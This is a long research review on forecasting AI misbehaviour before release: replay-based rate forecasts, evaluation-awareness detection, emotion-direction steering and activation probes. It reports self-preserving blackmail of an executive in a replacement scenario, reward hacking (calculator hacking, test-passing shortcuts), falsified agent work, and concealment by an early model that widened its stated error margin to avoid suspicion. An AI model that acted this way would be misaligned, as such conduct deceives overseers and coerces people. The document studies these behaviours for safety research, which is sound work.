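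Common categories dominate this average. Compared with the other method, the replay forecast did worst on fabricated facts, but its advantage on lying about tools, where it anticipated a threefold rise, was nearly as large. Without fabricated facts, it would have done better on average. A transcription error in the registration had put the old rate for fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Before the team corrected it, the replay forecasts looked better on average, though not significantly so. Because the result depends so much on one category, it is weak evidence for either method.

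Forecasting that a new model will misbehave at the old model's rate applies a relational statement about one model unchanged to the next. This forecast did about as well as running the new model on a huge sample of conversations, so such relational statements carry over quite well between successive models from one company. For instance, the rate of misrepresented work barely changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

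However, old rates cannot reveal a change, and developers most need to know about changes. GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the replay forecast was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in 8 of them. It was closer in only 3 of the other 9. Before release, developers don't know which rates will change, so they can't choose between the methods on this basis and must judge from the forecast. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in 8 categories, and the rate then moved in the forecast direction in 5 of them.

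The harassment figures suggest that forecasts would improve if they compared one replay with another, because a bias that affects both models would largely cancel. Replaying conversations with GPT-5.2 itself gave a harassment rate of 37.6, well below its actual rate of 56.0, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a similar factor. OpenAI has since adopted this comparison. Relative to a replay of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more forbidden sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. The test for these changes used a 10% threshold and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one unchanged category in ten would pass it by chance.

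### The calculator that looked like a search

The worst forecast concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well in training in a way the developers did not intend. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over the period. They later ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, and it detected the behaviour. This favours replaying conversations, since nobody would have written a test for something so odd, but it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

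For GPT-5.4, the replay gave a forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The forecast was for a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

To find out where such errors come from, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In this case the prefixes are exactly right, and any gap from the real rate must come from the replay software, the grading or chance. The whole error then splits into two factors:

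r_c(5.4 → 5.2) / r_c(5.4) = [r_c(5.4 → 5.4) / r_c(5.4)] × [r_c(5.4 → 5.2) / r_c(5.4 → 5.4)].

The first factor in brackets is the error from the simulated environment, and the second is the error from using an older model's conversations. They can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the simulated environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5).

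The same model, answering the same users, used its browser as a calculator at least eight times as often in the product as in the replay. Its weights were identical, so the difference must have come from its input, its tools or the settings of the software around it. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. They do not trace the calculator hacking to a particular difference. The browser is an obvious candidate, because a model can misuse it in the replay only if the replay offers it in the same way as the product.

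The error matters for relational statements in general. The statement "In conversations like these, GPT-5.4 does this at rate r" omitted a part of the context that made a large difference, and the people who built the system did not know it was missing.

OpenAI has since reported better agreement. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.5 itself, the median error for forbidden content was 1.2-fold, according to the GPT-5.6 system card. But OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.5 went unchecked, because the software had changed too much for a fair comparison with what happened.

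The same grader labels the replies before and after release, so step five cannot catch deception that the grader overlooks in both. The forecast and the outcome will then agree, but both will be too low. This problem could become more serious as chains of thought become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the graders relied on the chain of thought, some of that drop could come from a change in what Astra writes down.

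### Whether a replay looks like a test

Another reason to use real conversations is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT traffic and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations.

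The evaluations were mostly easy to spot. Some contained exam-style questions, and others contained requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

A transcript can be recognisable even if the model was not thinking about tests while it worked, so the team also searched the chains of thought for reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the model, which they call *metagaming*. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs on the alignment evaluations, which test for scheming and reward hacking. Explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the evaluation runs. In the replays, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of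 their values in real traffic.

Because a model can respond to its surroundings only through its input and its training, it will behave in a close enough replay as it would in use. A small slip in the imitation could undo this benefit, however, for a model that is better at noticing. GPT-5.2 is no longer a good guide here. In September 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentions being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. (A later section deals with whether models represent being tested in their activations.)

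### Rare failures, new tools and changed use

Like Brunswik's method, a replay can miss rare events. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has an even higher threshold. Using about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the team concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would notice any that appeared at least ten times.

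Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the skew. Suppose that 1% of conversations are risky, that the failure happens in one in 100,000 of those, and that it never happens elsewhere. The overall rate is then one in ten million. On average, a million random replays would produce 0.1 failures, while a million replays of risky conversations would produce ten. Multiplying the failure rate in the risky replays by 0.01 gives the overall rate. But this method requires knowing which conversations are risky. The broad statement about all of ChatGPT doesn't identify them, so rare failures require a narrower relational statement or some internal sign that identifies the dangerous cases.

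Usage also changes over time, for example between term time and holidays, or when a news event prompts new questions. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, but the categories that varied most changed more between models. OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. The team had sampled prefixes from a long period and concluded that prefixes from the latest weeks might have worked better.

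Much older conversations are still somewhat useful for forecasting. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers could use WildChat as a rough check on a company's claims, but so far it has been tested only on OpenAI's models and only for chat.

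Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the very damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's answer is to have another language model make up the tools' responses. For about 120,000 runs of Codex, its coding agent, by its own employees, it gave this simulator four aids:

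- the original run, including what the tools really returned;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. However, the original run is a less useful guide when the new agent takes a very different path, and developers have the most reason to worry about a new agent that behaves very differently.

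None of this produces conversations about a tool that does not exist yet. If a company gives a model access to users' bank accounts for the first time, last month's prefixes contain no requests to move money. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

### How far old behaviour constrains new behaviour

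When there is nothing suitable to replay, an observer has to infer behaviour in the new setting from behaviour in the old one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much this inference can establish for an idealised agent. The agent has a *world model*, a set of assumptions about what causes what, and always chooses the action it expects to work best. It is *grounded*, meaning that its expectations about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where the observer has watched it. The observer sees the agent's choices and their results but not its world model.

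Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B, where blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI is about to treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a value that 40% of the observed patients already had. Among that 40%, A always worked and B worked half the time. It may seem obvious that the AI will choose A.

But the data contain no information about how the other 60% would respond at the new blood pressure, so the AI may expect anything of them. It would put A's overall success rate at 0.4 if it expects A to fail for all of them, and at 1.0 if it expects A to work for all of them. For B, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The same record of behaviour is therefore compatible with opposite choices, because one world model that fits everything the observer has seen gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, while another gives 0.4 for A and 0.8 for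 B.

The general condition is simple when there is nothing else to distinguish the patients. Let p be the share who already had the new blood pressure, whichever treatment the AI chose, and let a and b be the success rates of A and B among them. The observer can rule out B only if A's worst case beats B's best case:

p·a > p·b + (1 − p), or equivalently a − b > (1 − p) / p.

Since a − b cannot exceed 1, p must be greater than one half. In the example, a − b = 0.5, so more than two thirds of the observed patients would need to have had the new blood pressure. Old behaviour is informative about a new setting to the extent that the old setting already included the new one.

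Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, the observer cannot rule out any choice. Watching the agent in several settings or knowing part of the causal structure narrows the possibilities. Dropping the assumption that the agent's expectations are exactly right widens them.

A replay of familiar conversations runs the new model and observes what it does, so these results do not limit it. They do apply to the bank-account case, where there is nothing to run the model on, but even there they only describe what an observer cannot rule out, which may be unlikely. Many of the world models that fit the data may be far-fetched, and a language model need not choose the action that is best according to any world model.

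The example is a good argument for looking inside the AI. An observer who knew which of the two world models the medical AI had would know which treatment it would choose, and could not learn this from any amount of further observation in the old setting. Bellot and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and hope their results will justify more work on designing and inferring world models. However, the observer would be predicting from a fairly complete account of the agent's causal beliefs, and a probe for a single state such as "the task is going badly" provides much less information.

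### From a forecast to a lower rate

A replay changes only the model that writes the reply. The conversation stays the same, so the difference between r_c(X → Y) and r_c(Y → Y) estimates the effect of replacing Y with X. A developer can use this estimate to decide whether to delay X or to choose between candidate models. But X and Y differ in billions of weights, and the comparison doesn't show which part of X's training raised the rate.

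Suppose the forecast rate of calculator hacking had been correct, at 35.2 per 100,000. The developer could respond by giving the model a proper calculator, offering the browser only when a question needs a search, adding an instruction to the system prompt, or changing how training rewards the use of tools. The developer could not tell from the forecast which of these would work.

The developer could then test the remedies by replaying the same prefixes with and without each one. If a new instruction halved the rate, 100,000 replays would give about 35 cases without it and 18 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one comparison in sixty, so the test would be worth running. At the rate of 1.7 that the faulty replay gave, the same test would yield about two cases without the instruction and one with it, too few to tell whether it worked. Replaying the flagged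 conversations many times would take less compute, but the developer would still need a random sample to check that the instruction did not cause trouble elsewhere.

Any such test is only as good as the replay environment. An environment that makes calculator hacking eight times rarer may also lack whatever the remedy is supposed to act on.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) takes a step towards more useful statements about coding agents by grouping flagged runs by the user's situation and by what the agent did wrong. The groups covered 86.4% of the flags, and much of the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came from particular habits. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored users' limits on code changes, and started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

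These descriptions resemble the if–then profiles of the children at summer camp. If a developer knows that the agent edits the code at rate r when the user only asks a question, they can instruct it to answer questions without touching any files, or add training examples of that situation. An overall rate would not show them which situation to address. However, the groups come from sorting cases after the fact, so they do not show that the question itself causes the edits. An unfinished task earlier in the conversation might be the cause, and then the new instruction would target the wrong situation. To find out, someone would have to add or remove the unfinished task and replay the conversation.

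## Emotion representations and blackmail in a test scenario

Replaying conversations can show how often a model will misbehave, but it doesn't identify a state inside the model that leads to the misbehaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for such states directly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words. Steering with some of these directions changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks and how often it blackmailed an executive in a fictional company. Anthropic had already studied the blackmail scenario by changing the model's situation, so there are both internal and relational statements about the same behaviour.

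### A direction for each emotion word

The researchers started with 171 words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If h̄_e is the average for stories about emotion e, and h̄ is the average across all the emotions, the direction for e is

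v_e = h̄_e − h̄.

Subtracting h̄ removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Since the stories for every emotion covered the same topics, the subtraction also removes most of the influence of topic.

The directions could still reflect things that have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which these varied most, taking enough of them to cover half the variance. They then removed these from each emotion direction:

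v′_e = v_e − Σₖ (v_e · uₖ) uₖ.

The main findings held without this step. But neutral text cannot be used to detect a confound that appears only alongside an emotion. For example, desperate people in stories usually also have little time and few options, and the procedure keeps whatever the model represents about those circumstances.

To check that the directions follow meaning and not just wording, the researchers wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, "afraid" became more active just before the model's reply and "calm" became less active. In another, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. The two doses made no systematic difference in the model's early layers, but in later layers "terrified" was more active for the larger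 dose. Since the user is cheerful in both versions, the direction was responding to the danger, not the user's mood.

### Steering a choice between tasks

Before turning to misbehaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the directions were related to the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings", and asked the model to choose between the activities in each pair, presented in both orders. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. An activity's score tended to be higher the more active "blissful" was while the model read about it (r = 0.71), and lower the more active "hostile" was (r = −0.74).

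These correlations could have come from a shared cause, so the researchers tested whether the emotion directions affected the scores. They added an emotion direction to the model's activations while it read half of the activities, and left the activations unchanged for the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. Across the 35 directions they tried, the size of the steering effect closely matched the earlier correlation (r = 0.85).

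This is good evidence that the directions affect stated preferences, but it doesn't amount to 35 separate confirmations. The emotion directions differ from one another most in how pleasant the emotion is, so much of the match may arise because making an option seem pleasant makes the model more likely to choose it. The researchers also picked the 35 to cover both positive and negative correlations, which tends to raise r. The push was also large, at half the average length of the activation vector. In the coding runs described earlier, task badness naturally rose by only about 2% of that length. The experiment therefore shows how a strong push affects preferences, but not how much of the model's ordinary preferences these directions explain.

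### Blackmail and impossible code

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes the blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" representation raised the rate, and adding the "calm" representation lowered it. When the researchers subtracted "calm", some replies became extreme, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

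Two other emotions had less obvious effects. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but when a large amount was added, the model told the whole company about the affair, giving up its leverage. Someone who counted only blackmail would have recorded this as an improvement. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, so the results don't support a general rule that unpleasant emotions make the model behave worse.

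The same two directions had similar effects on coding tasks. In one task, the model had to write a function that would sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. It wrote a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, which passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered the shortcut, and fell once the tests passed. Across similar tasks, adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating and adding the "calm" direction reduced it.

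When the researchers subtracted "calm", the cheating came with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning remained composed and methodical. In those cases, a reader could not have identified the model's state from its text. Because the researchers were steering the model, the result doesn't show how often an unsteered model is in such a state without any sign of it.

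These results favour an internal statement because it covers more cases, just as "thrombosis causes embolisms" covers more cases than "pregnancy causes embolisms". Steering with the directions, which were built from short stories, changed both blackmail in an office and cheating on a programming task. A relational statement that covered both would need a condition common to facing replacement and facing an impossible time limit. Steering also meets Skinner's condition that people be able to manipulate the inner state.

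### Whose desperation it is

"The model is desperate" would still be a misleading description of the condition, because in the blackmail scenario the "desperate" direction responded to the executive's desperation as well as to Alex's. It first became active as the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair. It became active again when the model, writing as Alex, reasoned that only seven minutes remained, and it returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

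Sofroniew and colleagues found this pattern more generally. They wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's, and measured the emotion directions at the end of each message and again just before the reply. The two readings were barely correlated (r = 0.11). The later reading predicted the reply's emotional tone better (r = 0.87) than the earlier one did (r = 0.59). When Claude writes a story, the directions reflect the characters' emotions. The researchers found no lasting emotional state of the assistant in these directions, although the model can keep track of what has happened to a character by attending to earlier tokens.

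The internal statement therefore has to specify where in the text the state occurs. A statement such as "when 'desperate' is high while the model reasons about what to do, it is more likely to blackmail" would fit the evidence. Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor these directions for early warnings of misbehaviour. An alarm that ignored position would go off whenever the model read a desperate email. An alarm that checked only the moment before a reply could still give false alarms, since "desperate" is also active then if a user writes that they have lost their job and received an eviction notice.

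The situation, such as a deadline or a run of failed tests, also activates the direction. A forecast for a new deployment would therefore also need to account for how often the state arises there, the equivalent of q in the invented coding example.

### The same scenario from the outside

The relational account of the same behaviour came first, in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put models from several companies in scenarios like Alex's and varied whether the fictional company planned to replace the model and whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that blackmail rates in these tests reached 96%, and that models still blackmailed people when the replacement shared their goals. The threat of replacement could therefore be enough to lead to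 blackmail without a conflict of goals.

Hryszko tested another relational condition, how the model's colleagues treat it. In his scenario, Alex again learned of an affair and of its planned replacement. He changed only one paragraph of the system prompt and kept the goal, the emails and the available actions the same. The neutral version gave facts about the company, such as its office locations. In the trust version, Alex's colleagues had valued its judgement for 18 months. In the distrust version, some colleagues doubted that AI was reliable, and a performance review was coming up. He ran each model 200 times on each version.

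| Runs with blackmail or other coercion | Neutral | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trust paragraph halved coercion by Gemini, and the distrust paragraph made no clear difference. The other three models coerced people too rarely for the experiment to show an effect. Unlike the neutral paragraph, the trust paragraph also told Alex that it was not being tested. That sentence may account for some of the effect, and testing a version without it would show how much.

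Hryszko argues that trust lowers coercion only if the model reasons about it. When he gave Gemini a private space for reasoning, trust lowered coercion from 42% to 20%. Without that space, it lowered coercion only from 42.4% to 35%. With 100 runs per condition, two reductions could differ this much by chance about one time in eight. Gemini also used the space in only 27% of the trust runs where it was available, so private reasoning can't be a simple explanation of the lower rate.

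Changing what the model can do may work better than changing how people describe their relation to it. Hryszko cites an experiment by Gomez (2025) on ten models, in which an outside channel for reporting concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%. A company can add such a channel without access to the model's weights.

The relational statements can also fail when the model or set-up changes. According to Hryszko, the models in the 2025 study had blackmail rates of at least 79%. One of them, Claude Opus 4, coerced people in only 2% of his neutral runs, although it again faced replacement and had compromising information. Hryszko thinks developers may have since trained or guarded their models against this kind of scenario, or his shorter version, with a single reply, may have put less pressure on them. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rarely blackmails anyone in the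 scenarios where the early snapshot did so 22% of the time. The statement "A model that faces replacement and has leverage will blackmail" therefore needs further conditions about the model and the set-up before it predicts much.

### Emotion or situation

The stories about desperate people are also compatible with a different account of the model's internal state. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model's behaviour may come from its representation of its situation, including how few options it has, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo its actions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so an emotion direction would capture part of this representation. Steering with "desperate" would then work only to the extent that it also changed how the model represents its situation.

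Part of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. As Peiris recounts it, steering the model toward pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it toward unpleasant ones made them less common. A "perfectionist" direction also reduced them, although perfectionism is a personality trait rather than an emotion. Peiris thinks that the "paranoid" and "perfectionist" directions both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

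Another example Peiris discusses is less convincing. When the model tried to prove something unprovable, its "desperate" representation became more active during the search and less active when the model settled on a trivial approach. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" representations became more active as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds it odd that a real functional emotion would be positive when the model had achieved nothing, but people are also pleased with wrong proofs as long as they believe them.

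Peiris also argues that if desperation caused cheating, the model's text should look desperate when researchers steer towards desperation. This doesn't follow, because in the interventionist sense a state can cause cheating without affecting the tone of the text. The better argument is that the "desperate" direction may overlap with a direction for having no options left, in which case steering with it doesn't separate their effects.

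The coding experiment by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues supports Peiris on this point, because task badness, a direction for how the work was going, gave better control over cheating than desperation did. However, the experiment used a different model and only one task.

If Peiris is right, the statement would still be internal, but its condition would be the model's own estimate of its situation, which can be wrong, rather than an emotion. The choice between emotion and situation matters most for monitoring. In one episode in Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card (2026), an early version of the model came across an answer it had instructions not to look at, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error so that it would not look suspicious. Meanwhile, internal features related to avoiding suspicion were active. These features are directions that a separate program had learned from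 the model's activations, without starting from a list of emotions. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions in such episodes. If they did not change while the other features were active, a monitor that tracked only the emotion directions would miss the concealment.

### If these are not emotions

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to the term "functional emotions", which Sofroniew and colleagues use for patterns of behaviour modelled on those of a person under the influence of an emotion. Both papers leave aside whether the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross ask whether its states do what emotions do in people, and they name two such functions.

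The first function of emotions is to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the person in it, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something similar. But brain studies have found that the same emotion produces activity patterns that vary between people and occasions, so a single, consistent pattern for fear looks to Goldenberg and Gross more like knowledge of what the word "fear" means. The researchers' method strengthens this objection, because averaging 1,200 stories gives one direction per word however much the stories differ. The comparison with brains is weaker, because people's brains differ but every copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same weights.

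The second function of emotions is to temporarily reorganise how a person thinks and acts. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act until the danger is over. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing comparable happens in Claude, because each token goes through the same fixed sequence of computations and the emotion directions affect the output as any other part of the context does. Their argument rests partly on a lack of measurements. Although the sequence is fixed, the weight the model gives each earlier token depends on its activations, so steering with "afraid" could in principle narrow the range of context it draws on. Researchers could test this by measuring those weights with and without steering.

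Even if both objections are right, the steering results remain. An experimenter who called the direction "number 43" would have seen the same changes in blackmail and cheating, and the state would be just as much a cause by Woodward's definition. But we could no longer predict the model's behaviour from what we know about emotional people, so the internal statement would cover only the settings where someone had tested it. The name "desperate" was useful for choosing which of 171 directions to test, but it is a poor guide to what happens next. The direction's activation fell as soon as the model had sent its blackmail threat, and a person would hardly calm down that quickly.

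### The directions in other models

Each new model needs its own emotion directions, and the method used on Claude may not produce ones that work. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied it to Gemma 2 27B, an open model not trained as an assistant. The 171 directions were arranged much as they were in Claude, and their main axis matched people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (r = 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude). But much of this arrangement was already present in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed numbers assigned to each token before any layer processes the context. A similar arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the directions affect behaviour in the same way, and Hollowell did not test steering.

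*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion directions changed the behaviour of models at every size it covers, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, though it also made Qwen models produce stray Chinese words. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study on the forum LessWrong, is closer to Anthropic's test. It used Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed the executive in 67% of unsteered runs. The experimenter used 20 pairs of sentences to build one direction from "calm" to "desperate". Steering towards "calm" reduced the blackmail rate to 13%, and steering towards "desperate" raised it to 80%.

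Even with only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the reduction is hard to attribute to chance, but the rise from 67% to 80% could easily be. The case study also checked whether the model's replies stayed coherent. At twice the strength, "calm" eliminated blackmail and left 73% of replies coherent, while four random directions of the same size made every reply incoherent. The case study included no comparison with random directions at the lower strength.

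The same experimenter trained a probe to predict whether Gemma was about to blackmail. By the end of the model's reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.74, but steering against its direction lowered the blackmail rate only to between 53% and 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. The probe's direction therefore predicted blackmail but gave no clear control over it. The reason is unclear, because this direction and the calm–desperate direction pointed mostly the same way, and the experimenter steered them at different layers and strengths.

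Further training can also change what an inner state does within one model. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reports that the effects of steering individual features often changed between the original model and the finished assistant. The finished model searched less for login details whether a feature for unsafe code was added or subtracted. It did the task in an ordinary way when the feature was subtracted, but refused more often when it was added. Anthropic found it hard to attribute changes in behaviour to particular features. In some cases it had more success searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of the behaviour, which suggests that training had directly reinforced something very similar.

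An open model like Gemma 3 12B would suit an experiment that joins the two accounts of blackmail. Hryszko changed the situation but did not measure the models' activations, while Anthropic steered the activations without changing how Alex's colleagues treated it. An experimenter could give Gemma the neutral and trust paragraphs and measure the "desperate" direction while it reasons. If trust lowered both this measurement and the rate of blackmail, the experimenter could keep the trust paragraph and add just enough of the direction to bring the measurement back to its neutral level. If blackmail also returned to its neutral rate, trust would be working through this state. If blackmail stayed low, trust would be working in some other way, and a developer who monitored only desperation would overestimate the risk wherever people treat the model as a trusted colleague.

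## Detectors that read a model's activations

Steering can show that an inner state affects behaviour, but a developer who wants an early warning has to read that state. The reading is useful only if it means the same thing in a new deployment as it did where researchers built the detector. Researchers have tested this most often for detectors of whether a model believes it is being tested and whether it is lying.

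### From contrasting prompts to a score

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a detector for the first property from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one has a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Let a(x) be the model's activations at one layer when it reaches the last token of prompt x, and let xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ be the "user" and "evaluator" versions of pair i. The direction v̂ and the score s are then

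v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)], v̂ = v / ‖v‖

s(x) = a(x) · v̂.

As with the emotion directions, subtracting removes what the versions share, and dividing by the length ‖v‖ gives a direction of length 1. A high score means the activations look more like those for a real user, and a low score means they look more like those for an evaluator.

The probe for overstated reports described earlier instead uses the weights w that best separate labelled examples, so it can rely on anything that happens to differ between the labelled groups. It usually scores better on similar data but can fail in more ways on other data.

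AUROC measures how well either kind of score ranks cases. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest answers tend to score higher than lies. Flipping the sign of the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but it takes some labelled examples from the new setting to know that the sign needs flipping.

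A monitor needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified work by agents. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. When the threshold flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If false alarms were independent across turns, an honest run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% threshold.

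That probe also used activations from a different company's model, GLM-4.7-Flash, taken while that model processed the records of Gemini's runs. The probe therefore detected something that a reader could pick up from the records, which may differ from the state that led Gemini to falsify its work.

### Six models and the difference between tests and use

Heidari and colleagues applied their direction to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. At the best layer, the scores separated WildChat prompts from MASK prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

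The score's sign was not always stable. In Nemotron, the largest model, the researchers also averaged the score over all the tokens in a prompt. They set a threshold using WildChat, a school mathematics benchmark and a common misconceptions benchmark, and applied it to MASK. In the middle and later layers, the score ranked the prompts the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A developer who had checked the detector on the mathematics and misconceptions benchmarks would have mistaken the MASK prompts for ordinary use.

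The researchers then tested whether the probe's score predicted what a model wrote. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rated the text from 0 (no sign that the model thought someone was testing it) to 3 (the model changed its answer for that reason). At least 93.9% of each model's texts received a 0. The absolute rank correlation between the probe's score and the rating was below 0.19 in every model and at every layer.

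That figure makes the probe look worse than it was, because so few texts had a rating above 0. If a share p of texts gets the same positive rating and the rest get 0, the rank correlation cannot exceed

√(3p(1 − p)),

even if the probe puts every positive text at the top. For Qwen3-32B, p was about 0.053, which gives a ceiling of 0.39. Its correlation of 0.188 is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.74 for picking out the positive texts, provided the sign was the expected one. For Nemotron, where p was 0.0017, even a perfect probe could not have passed 0.07.

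Random directions face the same ceiling, so they are a better comparison. The probe did no better than the random baseline in four of the six models and slightly better in the other two. This baseline is strict, since it takes the highest value from ten runs. All the prompts in this comparison were tests, and a probe that can tell tests from conversations may not be able to tell which tests a model will remark on. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a link between the state and the statements, but it gives developers no good reason to use the score to predict the statements.

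Steering gave a clearer result. Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular and some replies were empty. The researchers did not steer the other two models. They describe random-direction controls for the probe's scores but none for steering, so it is unclear how much of the rise was specific to this direction.

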